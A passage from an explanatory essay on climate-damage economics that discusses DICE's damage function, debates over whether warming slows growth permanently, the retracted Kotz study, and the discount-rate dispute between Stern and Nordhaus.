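- 0.5% is Barrage and Nordhaus's own judgement of what to add for missing sectors, uncertainty and recent research not yet in the synthesis.

Nearly half of the total therefore comes from one study and one judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus also assume that all three parts rise with the square of temperature, in line with recent reviews, and in proportion to output, so a world twice as rich loses twice as many dollars. The speed of warming does not affect damages in their model.

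Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the function to warming of up to 4°C, and in the working paper they put a "warning label" on its use at higher temperatures. At 6°C it gives a loss of 12.5%, a figure that comes entirely from extending the curve. Nobody has observed an economy in a world that hot, and the function has no threshold beyond which losses jump.

### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, co-author of the papers on averting catastrophes, made the best-known case against these models in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He argued that modellers have so much freedom in choosing inputs such as the discount rate that they can get almost any social cost of carbon they like. He criticised the damage function most harshly. He thought economists had neither theory nor data for estimating how much output a large rise in temperature would destroy, so they made up a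 convenient formula. He concluded that the models were almost useless for assessing a climate catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to worry, and that their computer code and exact dollar figures made them look far more scientific than they were.

The history of DICE partly supports this. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) traces the damage estimate to a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus put the measurable loss from 3°C of warming at about 0.25% of US national income. He suggested raising this to about 1% of world income to cover everything he could not measure, and called the adjustment "purely ad hoc". Three-quarters of the first estimate was therefore guesswork. In DICE-2023 the explicit judgement makes up about a sixth of the estimate, which is an improvement, though the published studies also have gaps.

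Tipping points give Pindyck a stronger case. Keen and colleagues report that the manual for an earlier version of DICE cited a 2008 survey of tipping points, led by Keen's co-author Timothy Lenton, to justify the model's smooth curve. But Lenton and his colleagues had warned in the survey that several parts of the climate system could pass a critical point this century. Nordhaus also took the survey's figure of 300 years for the Greenland ice sheet to be the time before anything critical happened, but it was the time the ice would take to melt once the process had begun. Estimates of how much tipping points raise the social cost of carbon still differ widely. Dietz and colleagues found that they add about 25%, whereas another study, cited by Keen and colleagues, found that including them in DICE could multiply it by more than eight.

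Keen and colleagues show convincingly that DICE leaves out serious dangers, but their conclusion that governments should stop using it to assess the risks of climate change goes further than their evidence. A regulator deciding on a boiler standard still needs some price for a tonne of carbon, and ignoring damage altogether would set that price at zero.

### How modellers answer

Modellers defend using a model partly on the grounds that its assumptions are stated openly. Anyone can find the 0.5% adjustment in DICE-2023, object to it and run the model without it, which is impossible with an official's intuition. Barrage and Nordhaus add that a model isn't meant to be an exact copy of the world, and that a simple one can show the trade-off between consumption now and later more clearly than a detailed one. These are good reasons to have a model, but they don't make the 0.5% figure any better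 founded.

Modellers also test how much changing an assumption affects the result. When Barrage and Nordhaus used a damage function based on work by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, with a loss of 9% at 3°C, the social cost of carbon on the best path rose from $50 to $124. With either that function or a 2% discount rate, the 2°C limit passes their cost-benefit test.

These tests help show which conclusions are robust. In the main results, the best path beats the 2°C limit by $12 trillion, or 0.2% of the present value of all future consumption. The damage function is too uncertain for a difference that small to mean much. Both policies beat current policies by more than $100 trillion. The model therefore gives fairly good grounds for cutting emissions faster than governments do now, but little reason to aim for 2.6°C instead of 2°C.

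A third answer is to replace the single figure with a distribution. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, built a model called GIVE that draws its uncertain inputs at random many times. Their mean estimate is $185 per tonne at a near-term discount rate of 2%, and the middle 90% of the results run from $44 to $413. This range avoids the false precision of a single figure, but it reflects uncertainty about only the four kinds of damage that GIVE includes: deaths from heat and cold, crop yields, energy spending and sea-level rise.

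Barrage and Nordhaus also point out that DICE's estimates are close to those of other recent models when the discount rates match. This agreement is some evidence against arithmetic and coding errors, but models that leave out the same harms can produce similar estimates that are all too low.

### Eight damage estimates in one model

If damage functions were truly arbitrary, estimates from different research teams would have little in common even after a modeller made all their other assumptions the same. Kopits and colleagues, who work at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Stanford and Berkeley, carried out almost exactly this test for the United States. (The views are their own, not the agency's.)

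Kopits and colleagues took eight published studies that use historical data to estimate how temperature affects GDP. The studies' headline projections are hard to compare because they differ in starting temperature, climate model and assumed future growth. The researchers turned each study's main result into a damage function and ran it 10,000 times in the GIVE framework, with the same discounting and the same projections of population, growth, emissions and warming for all eight.

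With common projections, seven of the eight studies gave an average loss of between 0.4% and 3.4% of US GDP in 2100. With the studies' own code and a very high emissions scenario, the range had been 1.6% to 13.8%. Differences in inputs other than damage had caused some of that spread, and the losses are lower partly because the common projections involve less warming. The eighth study, by Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, gave 16.5%, because in their model warming slows growth permanently.

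The seven studies imply that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 does between $10 and $65 of damage to the United States, at a near-term discount rate of 2%. The eighth implies $1,000. These figures exclude harm to other countries, so they are not comparable with DICE's $66, which covers the whole world.

The results partly support Pindyck's argument. Seven teams using different statistical methods estimated GDP losses within a factor of about nine of one another, so the data do narrow the range considerably. But changing only the damage function still moves the social cost of carbon by a factor of more than six, or 100 if we include the eighth study, so a regulator can't treat either $10 or $65 as a measurement.

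The comparison also shows how much GDP leaves out. When Kopits and colleagues added deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke to the studies that find some lasting effect on GDP, the range rose to between $46 and $99, and the average more than doubled. But the older method of adding up damage sector by sector seems to miss a lot of ordinary economic harm. In GIVE, market damage makes up only about $2 of a US total of $24 a tonne, and that $2 is well below the lowest of the eight estimates.

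All eight studies base their estimates on year-to-year changes in temperature that countries have already experienced. They can't capture a large rise in sea level or the collapse of an ice sheet, so the test doesn't address Pindyck's point about catastrophe. A modeller of AI risk wouldn't even have a comparable record of past damage to fit a curve to.

### The Energy Department's doubts

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science. Its announcement, *Department of Energy Issues Report Evaluating Impact of Greenhouse Gasses* (2025), says that Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose the review's five authors. The review's economics chapter, *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025), resembles Pindyck's critique in places but leads to the opposite policy. Pindyck worried that the models overlook catastrophe, whereas the chapter argues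 that mainstream economics finds the damage from warming too small to justify aggressive emissions cuts.

The chapter describes the social cost of carbon as "not intrinsically informative" about the effects of climate change. On this view, the figure gives the dollar cost of emitting a tonne only if the assumptions about climate, damage and discounting hold, and a higher figure is not evidence for those assumptions. The chapter argues that the EPA raised its preferred value about fivefold in 2023 by changing assumptions whose validity was a separate question.

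The logic is right, and the chapter's own account of DICE illustrates it. In the 2018 version, the best path allowed 3.5°C of warming, and holding warming to 2.5°C was $43 trillion worse than doing nothing. In DICE-2023, the best path allows 2.6°C, and even a limit of 2°C is $107 trillion better than current policies. Between the two versions, Barrage and Nordhaus raised the damage estimate by about half, lowered the discount rate and allowed policy to reduce other greenhouse gases as well as industrial carbon dioxide. The chapter mentions that the newer version recommends stronger action, but the chapter's summary still says that capping warming well above the Paris target "would be worse than doing nothing".

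But a conditional figure can still be informative. The estimated cost of a pension scheme also depends on assumptions about interest rates and lifespans, and that is no reason for a government to ignore it. The social cost of carbon is as reliable as the evidence for its inputs, and calculating it shows which inputs matter most. The chapter itself relies on such estimates. It cites a run of FUND, with a less sensitive climate and larger benefits to crops from carbon dioxide, as evidence that the true cost may be close to zero, and it uses mainstream estimates to argue that many existing regulations fail a cost-benefit test.

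Climate scientists criticized the Department of Energy's report as a whole. In *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp write that the evidence for human-caused warming and its dangers has grown stronger since 2009, and that the report "fails to adequately represent this reality". If the report understates the physical danger, its economic conclusions will also understate the damage, because every damage estimate starts from a projection of warming and its effects.

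The economics chapter also infers that the net effect of warming on world output is "likely positive", citing a study by Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton (2021) whose 95% interval for the effect in 2100 runs from −86% to +388%. This inference is flawed because the positive end looks bigger only because gains compound without limit, while losses stop at 100%. Converted to growth rates over 80 years, −86% is a drag of 2.5 percentage points a year and +388% is a boost of 2.0 points. If the uncertainty is symmetric in the growth rate, the middle of the interval is a loss of about 17%.

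An interval that wide is weak evidence for either a loss or a gain. The chapter leaves out a more informative result from the same study. Nath and colleagues report that the version Newell and his co-authors preferred, in which warming lowers the level of output but not its growth rate, implies that several degrees of warming would reduce world GDP by 1% to 3%.

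## Whether damage lowers output once or slows growth for good

In DICE, warming reduces only the current year's output, whereas Burke, Hsiang and Miguel assume that a hotter climate slows growth for as long as it stays hot. According to Nath and colleagues, this difference explains why the projected loss of world GDP in 2099 from unchecked warming is 2 to 3% in some studies and 20 to 30% in others.

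The difference appears even in a two-equation model in which technology A grows at rate g, output Y equals A, and warming does 1% damage every year.

- If the harm falls on output, Y = 0.99 × A, and next year's technology is (1 + g) × A.
- If it falls on technology, Y = A, and next year's technology is 0.99 × (1 + g) × A.

In either case, output after one year is 1% lower than it would have been without the harm. After 75 years, it is still 1% lower if the harm falls on output, but 53% lower if it falls on technology, because the yearly losses to technology compound (0.99 to the power of 75 is 0.47). This is the drag formula again, with a drag of one percentage point.

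Damage to buildings and machines has a much smaller effect than damage to technology, which in standard growth theory is the only way warming can slow growth permanently. Suppose warming destroys an extra 1% of the capital stock every year, in an economy with DICE's exponent of 0.3 on capital, a fixed saving rate, ordinary wear of 10% a year and growth of 3%. Output falls further behind until it is about 3% lower than it would have been, and then the gap stops widening, because a smaller stock loses less to wear and the same saving rate can maintain it. Nguyen (2026), in *Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output*, finds that lasting warming lowers output more in economies that use more capital and longer-lived capital.

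### Looking for the rebound

Researchers can in principle use growth statistics to tell the two cases apart. Suppose one hot year is followed by normal ones. If the heat lowered only that year's output, by 1%, growth is a point lower than normal in the hot year and a point higher in the next, when output returns to its old path. If the heat damaged technology, growth falls by a point and then returns to normal, so output stays 1% below its old path. To detect a rebound, researchers have to relate growth to the temperatures of earlier years as well as the current year's.

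Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken pioneered this approach in 2012. They related each country's yearly growth to its average temperature and rainfall, as Kopits and colleagues explain. A rise of 1°C significantly reduced growth in poor countries, while the effect in rich countries was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Dell and her co-authors added the previous ten years' weather, they found that temperature affected growth for at least a decade.

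Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) allowed the effect to depend on how hot a country already is. In their data, growth is highest at an average temperature of about 13°C and falls off on either side. Their main equation relates growth to the current year's temperature and leaves out earlier years, so it can't detect a rebound and in effect assumes there is none. Carried forward to 2099 with 3.7°C of warming, it implies a loss of 27% of world GDP. Compared with a world without warming, sub-Saharan Africa would be 86% poorer and Europe's income would be nearly twice as high. Burke and his co-authors warned that their data could not cleanly separate a lower level of output from slower growth.

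Nath and colleagues tested how much leaving earlier years out of a regression can distort its results. They simulated economies in which heat reduced only the current year's output, and temperature and growth both tended to persist from one year to the next, as they do in real data. A regression without earlier years wrongly found an effect on growth. When they added earlier temperatures to Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's equation, the estimated effects in later years partly offset the initial loss.

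Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) compared 800 plausible equations by how well each predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Their preferred version implies a loss of 1 to 3% of world GDP. The equations with lasting effects on growth gave a very wide range of losses for 2100, much wider than the range from equations with effects on the level of output. Newell and his co-authors found no statistically significant effect of temperature on world growth, but this does not show that the effect is zero.

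Throughout this literature, the choice of equation seems to influence how long damage is estimated to slow growth. Kopits and colleagues note that studies using simpler equations project either a temporary or a permanent effect on growth, while studies using more flexible methods, which also control for past growth, project something in between. The simpler equations can hardly produce an intermediate result, so its absence from those studies is only weak evidence against it.

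### Growth effects inside DICE

The choice also changes the policy a model recommends. In 2015 Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz put Dell, Jones and Olken's growth effects into DICE, split the world into a rich and a poor region, and allowed societies to adapt over time. In The Conversation's *The economic cost of climate change*, Diaz explains that under the policy the standard model recommended, emissions peaked around 2050 and warming passed 3°C by 2100. The policy from the modified model eliminated emissions in the near future and kept warming well below 2°C. The modified model also gave a social cost of carbon several times higher than the standard one.

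Diaz did not want companies or regulators to act on the higher figure. Her main conclusion was that the social cost of carbon is much more uncertain than earlier estimates had suggested. This seems right, because Dell and her co-authors had evidence about roughly the first ten years after a change in temperature, and the modified DICE's results depend on what happens over a century or more.

### Technology crosses borders

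Nath and colleagues looked for the missing evidence in the history of economic growth. Their argument starts from the fact that countries do not invent everything they use. In their model, a country's technology next year is

m × Q^(1−ω) × F^ω,

where Q is its own technology this year, F is the technology of the leading countries, and m measures how well the country adopts and develops new methods. The spillover parameter ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the country builds on foreign technology.

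At ω = 1, a country builds entirely on the frontier. A single bad year has no lasting effect, and a permanent fall in m lowers income once without affecting later growth. At ω = 0, the country builds only on what it already has, so a single bad year makes it permanently poorer and a permanent fall in m permanently slows its growth. At values in between, a permanent fall in m slows growth only until catching up with the frontier offsets the loss. The country then grows as fast as everyone else but stays poorer by a fixed percentage.

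The equation turns the two-line model into a continuous scale. If warming permanently lowers m by 1% and the frontier keeps growing as before, the losses are:

| ω | Loss after 10 years | Loss after 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.08 | 6.9% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 8.8% | 32% |
| 0 | 9.6% | 53% |

A researcher who can follow the effects for only ten years has to distinguish a loss of 8.8% from one of 9.6% to know whether the loss after 75 years will be 32% or 53%. Economic data are rarely that precise. The table also shows why, as Kopits and colleagues found, even a small departure from permanent growth effects greatly reduces the projected loss.

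Several facts suggest that ω is above zero. Larger rich countries file far more patents than smaller ones, but their productivity grows no faster. Using data from 1960 to 2019, Nath and colleagues tested whether each country's productivity matched the world average. They could reject an average level for 55 to 70% of countries, but an average growth rate for only 2 to 9%. Countries thus stay rich or poor for a long time, but they seldom grow unusually fast or slowly for long. Nath and colleagues also estimated ω directly from these productivity records and got about 0.07.

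The same pattern holds for heat. A country that is 1°C hotter than another is on average 8% poorer, but its growth from 1970 to 2019 was only 0.025 percentage points a year lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hot countries may be poor for reasons other than heat, so the 8% is not an estimate of the damage from heat. The growth figures are harder to reconcile with heat permanently slowing growth, because hot countries would then have fallen further behind every decade.

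### From one hot year to a century of warming

To measure the effect of temperature itself, Nath and colleagues isolated the part of each year's temperature that earlier years did not predict and tracked GDP for the next nine years. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, such as India, an unexpected 1°C of warming lowered GDP by about 1.1% in the same year, and GDP was still about 1.7% lower five years later. Around a fifth of the extra heat also remained after five years, so warmth in the later years caused part of the lasting loss. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the total GDP response over ten years by the total temperature response. This gave a long-run loss of about 5% per degree in a country as hot as India and a gain of about 5% per degree in one as cold as Norway.

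They applied these ratios to a scenario with 3.7°C of global warming by 2099 and compared three assumptions:

| | Heat affects that year's output only | Slowdown persists, then fades | Slowdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −2.2% | −11.5% | −26.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −4.8% | −20.6% | −86.1% |
| Asia | −4.0% | −18.0% | −73.3% |
| North America | −1.4% | −9.6% | −20.0% |
| Europe | +0.4% | +0.6% | +96.6% |

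The last column uses Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's estimates. The middle column comes from a version that removes the effects of anything that affected all countries in the same year. A second version keeps those effects but controls for world growth and American productivity, and gives a world loss of 6.8%. Slower innovation in the leading countries would add just under a percentage point to the world loss in either version. Nath and colleagues summarise the range as 8 to 13%.

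That range doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. Using the spillover model to continue the effects beyond ten years raised the loss in the first version from 12% to 20%. About 35% of the world's people live in countries that would become hotter on average than any country in the historical data, so the projections for those countries extrapolate beyond the observed data. The temperature data alone do not rule out permanent effects, because the best estimates for ω, 0.08 or 0.21 depending on the version, have margins of error that include zero. The case against a permanent slowdown in individual countries therefore rests mostly on the growth records. That case is strong because countries with very different climates have had decades to diverge.

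More recent work also points to slowdowns that last but eventually fade. *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that warming of 0.01°C a year above historical norms lowers growth in world GDP per head by 0.05 percentage points a year while the warming continues. That adds up to a loss of about 5% per degree, compared with 2.2 to 3.5% in Nath and colleagues' main results. Centorrino and colleagues also find losses in cold and rich countries, so the gains other studies project for northern Europe are doubtful.

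### One planet's temperature

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) get much larger losses without assuming any permanent effect on growth. They set out to measure the effects of global temperature that countries share when the whole planet has a hot year. A study that compares countries and removes whatever happened to all of them in the same year also removes those shared effects.

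They used two datasets, one covering 43 countries from 1860 to 2019 and the other 173 countries from 1960 to 2019. In each, they isolated swings in global temperature around its long-run trend, such as those caused by El Niño, volcanoes and solar cycles, and tracked world GDP per head afterwards. In the 173-country dataset, a warm swing, scaled up to 1°C, lowered GDP by 14% after six years (95% interval: 6% to 22%). In the longer dataset, the loss peaked at 18%. Only about half of the extra warmth lasted through those years, so the loss from a permanent 1°C rise is larger, at 22% to 34%.

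Bilal and Känzig then built a growth model in which heat lowers productivity persistently but does not change its long-run growth rate. In the model, another 2°C of warming between 2024 and 2100 leaves world GDP per head 53% lower than it would be without that warming (95% interval 29% to 77%). The social cost of carbon is above $1,200 a tonne. When they used each country's own temperature instead, a permanent 1°C rise lowered GDP by only 3% and the social cost of carbon fell to $149 a tonne.

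They argue that the difference arises because droughts, storms and extreme rainfall depend on the temperature of the whole planet, especially the oceans. A hot year for the world therefore predicts many more of these extremes than a hot year in one country. In their calculations, extreme weather accounts for about half of the effect of global temperature, which leaves the other half unexplained.

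A serious weakness of the method is that a study of global temperature has only 60 or 160 years of data, however many countries it includes. Anything else that affected the world economy in a hot year can therefore distort the result. Kopits and colleagues left the 2024 version out of their comparison partly for this reason. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, tried several shorter periods, and removed the effects of El Niño and volcanic eruptions. Their estimates stayed similar, which makes a coincidence less likely, but the number of independent years is still small.

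Bilal and Känzig estimate that world GDP per head would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019, and that by 2019 warming had cut annual world growth by a third. Nath and colleagues estimate that the past half-century of warming has made the world economy 0.4 to 0.8% smaller. These estimates of past losses differ by a factor of at least 25. Bilal and Känzig reply that the losses built up too slowly to stand out from ordinary economic fluctuations. That is possible, but it would also make the larger estimate hard to confirm from world GDP figures.

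The paper's headline figure has also changed. DeSmith's *Revising the cost of climate change* reported that the earlier version found a 12% loss per degree and a social cost of carbon of $1,056. The published version puts the loss per degree at over 20%. Most of this increase seems to come from a change in what the figure measures. The 12% was the peak loss, reached after six years, and the equivalent in the published version is 14%. The new headline figure is the loss from a permanent 1°C rise. The projected loss from another 2°C of warming rose only from 50% to 53%.

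### The retraction of Kotz, Levermann and Wenz

One way to get more data is to divide countries into regions. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in *Nature*, used 40 years of records from more than 1,600 regions. It projected that warming would cut world income by 19% within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. Forbes and other outlets reported a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that a network of central banks and financial supervisors had based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper.

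In one of two critiques that *Nature* published in August 2025, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who also worked on the 2015 study, traced much of the result to Uzbekistan. *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), from the Potsdam Institute (PIK), where Kotz and his co-authors worked, explains that Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted with the wrong kind of exchange rate, so its output appeared to jump when a different source took over in 2000. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the original paper implied a 62% loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies, and that dropping Uzbekistan brought it into line with them.

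The other critique, Schötz (2025) in *Matters Arising*, showed that regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together, with an average correlation of 0.65 after the model had accounted for climate and other factors. The dataset has about 20 regions per country, and at that correlation their average contains about as much information as the average of 1.5 independent regions. Kotz et al. had treated the regions as independent. Once Schötz allowed for the correlation, the results were no longer statistically significant, and the date when damage under high and low emissions would become distinguishable moved from 2049 to beyond 2100.

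Kotz and his co-authors fixed the Uzbek data, changed the model and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km of each other. The central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the 500 km allowance did not solve the problem, because distant regions in the same economy are also correlated. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction. The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), planned to submit a new version for peer review.

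The retraction shows how fragile a projection to 2100 can be when it depends on growth over a few decades, even with data from 1,600 regions. It is not evidence that warming does little economic harm, because the studies the critics used as a benchmark find substantial losses.

### How long a record would have to be

A drag on growth that matters over a century can be far too small to detect in existing records. Suppose a country's growth varies around a steady trend by about two percentage points from year to year. Sixty years of data then determine its average growth only to within about half a point either way. Over 75 years, growing half a point faster would leave output 45% above the trend, and growing half a point slower would leave it 31% below. Detecting a drag of 0.1 points would take about 1,600 years of data, even if nothing else changed the trend. Data from more countries would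 help only to the extent that their growth varies independently. Studies of hot and cool years can detect smaller effects than this, but can follow them for only about a decade.

The evidence that countries' growth rates stay together does not rule out one kind of permanent slowdown. If warming reduces innovation in the leading countries, growth slows everywhere and no gap appears between countries. Nath and colleagues include this effect in their projection as a permanent drag on frontier growth of 0.04 or 0.09 percentage points a year, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence for it. The drag accounts for less than one percentage point of the loss in 2099. But if it lasted forever, and later generations counted almost as much as people today, nearly all of its harm would come after 2099.

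## The discount rate

A drag on growth that continues for centuries mostly harms people who are not yet born. Its cost today therefore depends on the discount rate, which economists usually calculate from pure time preference, the elasticity of marginal utility and expected growth. The formula that combines them is named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of national saving in 1928.

### The Ramsey rule

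Suppose people can give up a little consumption today in return for a little more in t years. One unit given up today costs u′(C₀) in welfare, where u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit. A unit received in t years is worth u′(Cₜ) to whoever gets it, and pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−ρt). With the standard utility function, u′(C) = C^(−η). If consumption per head grows at rate g, a later unit is worth

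e^(−ρt) × (Cₜ/C₀)^(−η) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

times as much as a unit today. That value shrinks each year at the rate

r = ρ + ηg.

A future pound counts for less because it comes later (ρ) and because the people who receive it will be richer (ηg). If they will be poorer, g is negative and the discount rate can fall below zero. Ackerman (2007) points out in *Debating Climate Economics* that, at a negative rate, £100 of future benefits would be worth more than £100 today.

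The rule holds only for small changes around a given path of consumption. A catastrophe can change g itself, so no single discount rate applies to it. Stern's team therefore added up expected utility directly, and in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* they used the discount rate mainly to explain what drove their results.

### Stern against Nordhaus

Stern's ρ of 0.1%, η of 1 and average growth of 1.3% a year give a rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. In his 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With growth of about 2%, his rate is 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%.

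The table shows how each rate discounts a loss of $100. The last column gives the range in which a project passes at one rate and fails at the other. A project below that range fails at both rates, and one above it passes at both.

| Years until the loss | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 5.5% | Ratio | Loss prevented per $1 spent now, where the rates disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $87 | $59 | 1.5 | $1.15 to $1.71 |
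| 30 | $66 | $20 | 3.3 | $1.52 to $5 |
| 50 | $50 | $6.90 | 7.3 | $2 to $15 |
| 100 | $25 | $0.47 | 53 | $4 to $211 |

For a danger ten years away, the discount rate changes the decision only in close cases. On either view, a government should go ahead if it can prevent $3 of harm per dollar spent, but not if it can prevent only $1. Uncertainty about the danger will usually matter far more than the discount rate. For a danger a century away, most projects anyone would seriously propose are worth funding on one view but not the other.

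Real policies prevent losses at many dates, so the overall effect lies in between. Ackerman reports that when Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's discount rate, the social cost of carbon rose roughly eightfold, from under $20 to $159 per ton of carbon (about $5 and $43 per ton of carbon dioxide). Stern's figure was $311 per ton of carbon, so about half of it came from something other than discounting.

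Economists also disagreed about whether the discount rate decided Stern's case for spending about 1% of output on cutting emissions. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought it did. He took 6% as the profession's typical rate, based on a ρ of 2%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%. A loss 100 years from now counts about 100 times as much at Stern's rate of 1.4% as at 6%, and Weitzman thought the spending was clearly worthwhile at Stern's rate but clearly not at 6%.

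Kenneth Arrow accepted Stern's estimates of costs and benefits but not his discount rate. With η at 2 and the more sensitive climate, he found that the benefits exceeded the costs for any ρ below 8.5%, far above anything economists had proposed. He treated the benefit as a rise in growth from 1.2% to 1.3% a year. At a ρ of 8.5%, the formula for η = 2, L = d/(ρ + g), gives a loss of 1.0% for a permanent drag of 0.1 points, which equals the cost.

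Arrow's result depends heavily on this way of stating the benefit. At a ρ of 8.5%, about 95% of the discounted harm from a constant drag comes within 50 years, whereas most of the damage in the climate models comes later. Arrow's conversion moved losses to earlier dates, when even a high discount rate leaves them some weight, so his result is weaker evidence than the 8.5% suggests.

In the Stern team's own tests, the central loss of 10.9% fell to 3.3% with ρ at 1.5%, and to 3.4% with η at 2. Both figures still exceed the 1% cost, though changing both parameters together would lower the loss further. Making damage rise with the cube of temperature increased the central loss to 34.2%, so the damage function can matter as much as the discount rate.

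### Ethics or markets

Stern's team defended a ρ near zero on ethical grounds. With ρ at 2% a year, someone born in 2008 counts about half as much as someone born in 1973 solely because they were born later. The team called this discrimination by date of birth. People may prefer to have good things sooner in their own lives, but that preference does not entitle them to give less weight to other people's lives.

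Nordhaus thought the discount rate should reflect how people behave. If they cared about every generation equally, they would save far more than they do. He also wanted the rate to match the return on capital, which he put at about 5% a year after inflation. If a dollar spent on cutting emissions prevents $100 of damage a century from now, but the same dollar invested at 5.5% would grow to $211, people then would be better off with the investment.

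This second argument doesn't depend on valuing future people less, but it does require somebody to set up the fund and every government for a century to leave it alone. Stern's team added that nobody knows what investments will earn over such a long period. Private returns may also overstate what society gains, because they leave out the damage the investments do to the climate. And a government that invests first and deals with warming later will face higher costs and some irreversible losses.

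The argument about saving has more technical force. In an economy where capital earns a fixed return R and technology never improves, the best share of income to save is (R − ρ)/(ηR). With R at 4% and Stern's values, the share is 97.5%, which is absurd. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, and Nordhaus both raised similar objections. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, replied that the result comes from leaving out technical progress, which makes people richer without any saving. With growth of 1.3% a year from technology, DICE's exponent of 0.3 on capital and depreciation of 10% a year, Stern's values imply a saving rate of about 30%, which is high, though some countries save as much.

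Anyone who bases the discount rate on market returns must also choose which market to use. When Stern's team wrote, 50-year inflation-protected British government bonds paid 0.4% a year, less than a tenth of Nordhaus's return on capital. Much of the difference compensates investors for risk. Shares tend to lose value in a slump, when people most need the money, so investors demand a higher return to hold them. A project that works like insurance, with benefits that come mainly in bad times, should be discounted at a lower rate than the return on shares, whatever one thinks about future generations. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), written for the British Treasury, recommends a lower rate for pandemic preparedness for this reason.

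Dasgupta agreed with Stern about ρ but thought η should be between 2 and 4. A higher η gives more weight to the poor, and if growth continues, people today are poorer than later generations, which is a reason to ask less of them. Stern's team replied that anyone who takes this view should also want drastic redistribution now. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to one person as to another who is five times richer, so a transfer would be justified even if 95% of it were lost. Dasgupta could accept that conclusion, and his strong views on equality suggest he would, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants a high η only in climate models.

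η also measures aversion to risk and to inequality among people alive today, so economists can estimate it in several ways. *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* notes that the evidence can conflict. A modeller who takes η from investors' choices therefore assumes an answer to a moral question about inequality that the investors never considered.

The argument for using market rates is strong for an ordinary project over 20 or 30 years, because the government could invest the money elsewhere. It is weaker over a century, because almost no markets extend that far, and when money can't replace what is lost. But the case for a low ρ doesn't prove that any particular prevention project is the best way to help future generations.

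### What experts recommend

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting which rate they would use for long-term public projects. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), they reported a median of 2% and a mean of about 2.3%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and over 90% accepted a rate between 1% and 3%. So the profession was less divided than the argument between Stern and Nordhaus had suggested.

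At 2%, a $100 loss in a century is worth $14 today, a little over half of Stern's figure and about 30 times Nordhaus's. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority of respondents gave much higher values, which raised the mean to 1.1%.

When the researchers put each expert's own values for ρ, η and growth into the Ramsey rule, the average rate was about 3.5%, well above what the experts recommended. Many experts evidently considered other factors too, such as uncertainty about growth or goods that money can't replace. The 2% is a considered judgement by informed people that rests only partly on the Ramsey rule.

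The same four researchers later put similar questions to philosophers and published the results in 2023 as *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. This agreement makes a rate near 2% easier to defend in public, but it doesn't settle the ethical question, because a change in growth or in the evidence could affect one group's reasons and not the other's.

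### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

A government that can't decide between discount rates of 1.4% and 5.5% should average what a later dollar is worth today at each rate, then work out a single rate from that average. Weitzman showed in 1998 that averaging the rates themselves, which gives 3.45%, is wrong for the distant future.

Suppose each rate has a 50% chance of being right. A loss of $100 in a century is then worth either $25 or $0.47 today, an average of $12.70. A single rate of 2.1% gives the same value. The equivalent rate is 3.2% for a loss in ten years and 1.7% for one in 200 years. As the horizon lengthens, the value calculated at the high rate adds less and less to the average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate that anyone thinks possible.

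Christian Gollier, a French economist, found that a similar calculation seems to prove the opposite, that the discount rate rises with time. A dollar invested for a century grows to $4 at 1.4% and to $211 at 5.5%. The average is about $108, which implies a rate of 4.8%. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman reconciled the two calculations by accounting for the fact that a dollar is worth less when high returns have made people rich. With this adjustment, both methods give a rate that declines with time.

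The decline depends on uncertainty that lasts. If the rate varied randomly between 1.4% and 5.5% from year to year, the high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective long-run rate would stay near the middle. Freeman and Groom looked for lasting uncertainty in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and short-lived to lower the long-run rate much. Only the possibility of persistently slower growth had a sizeable effect, lowering the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

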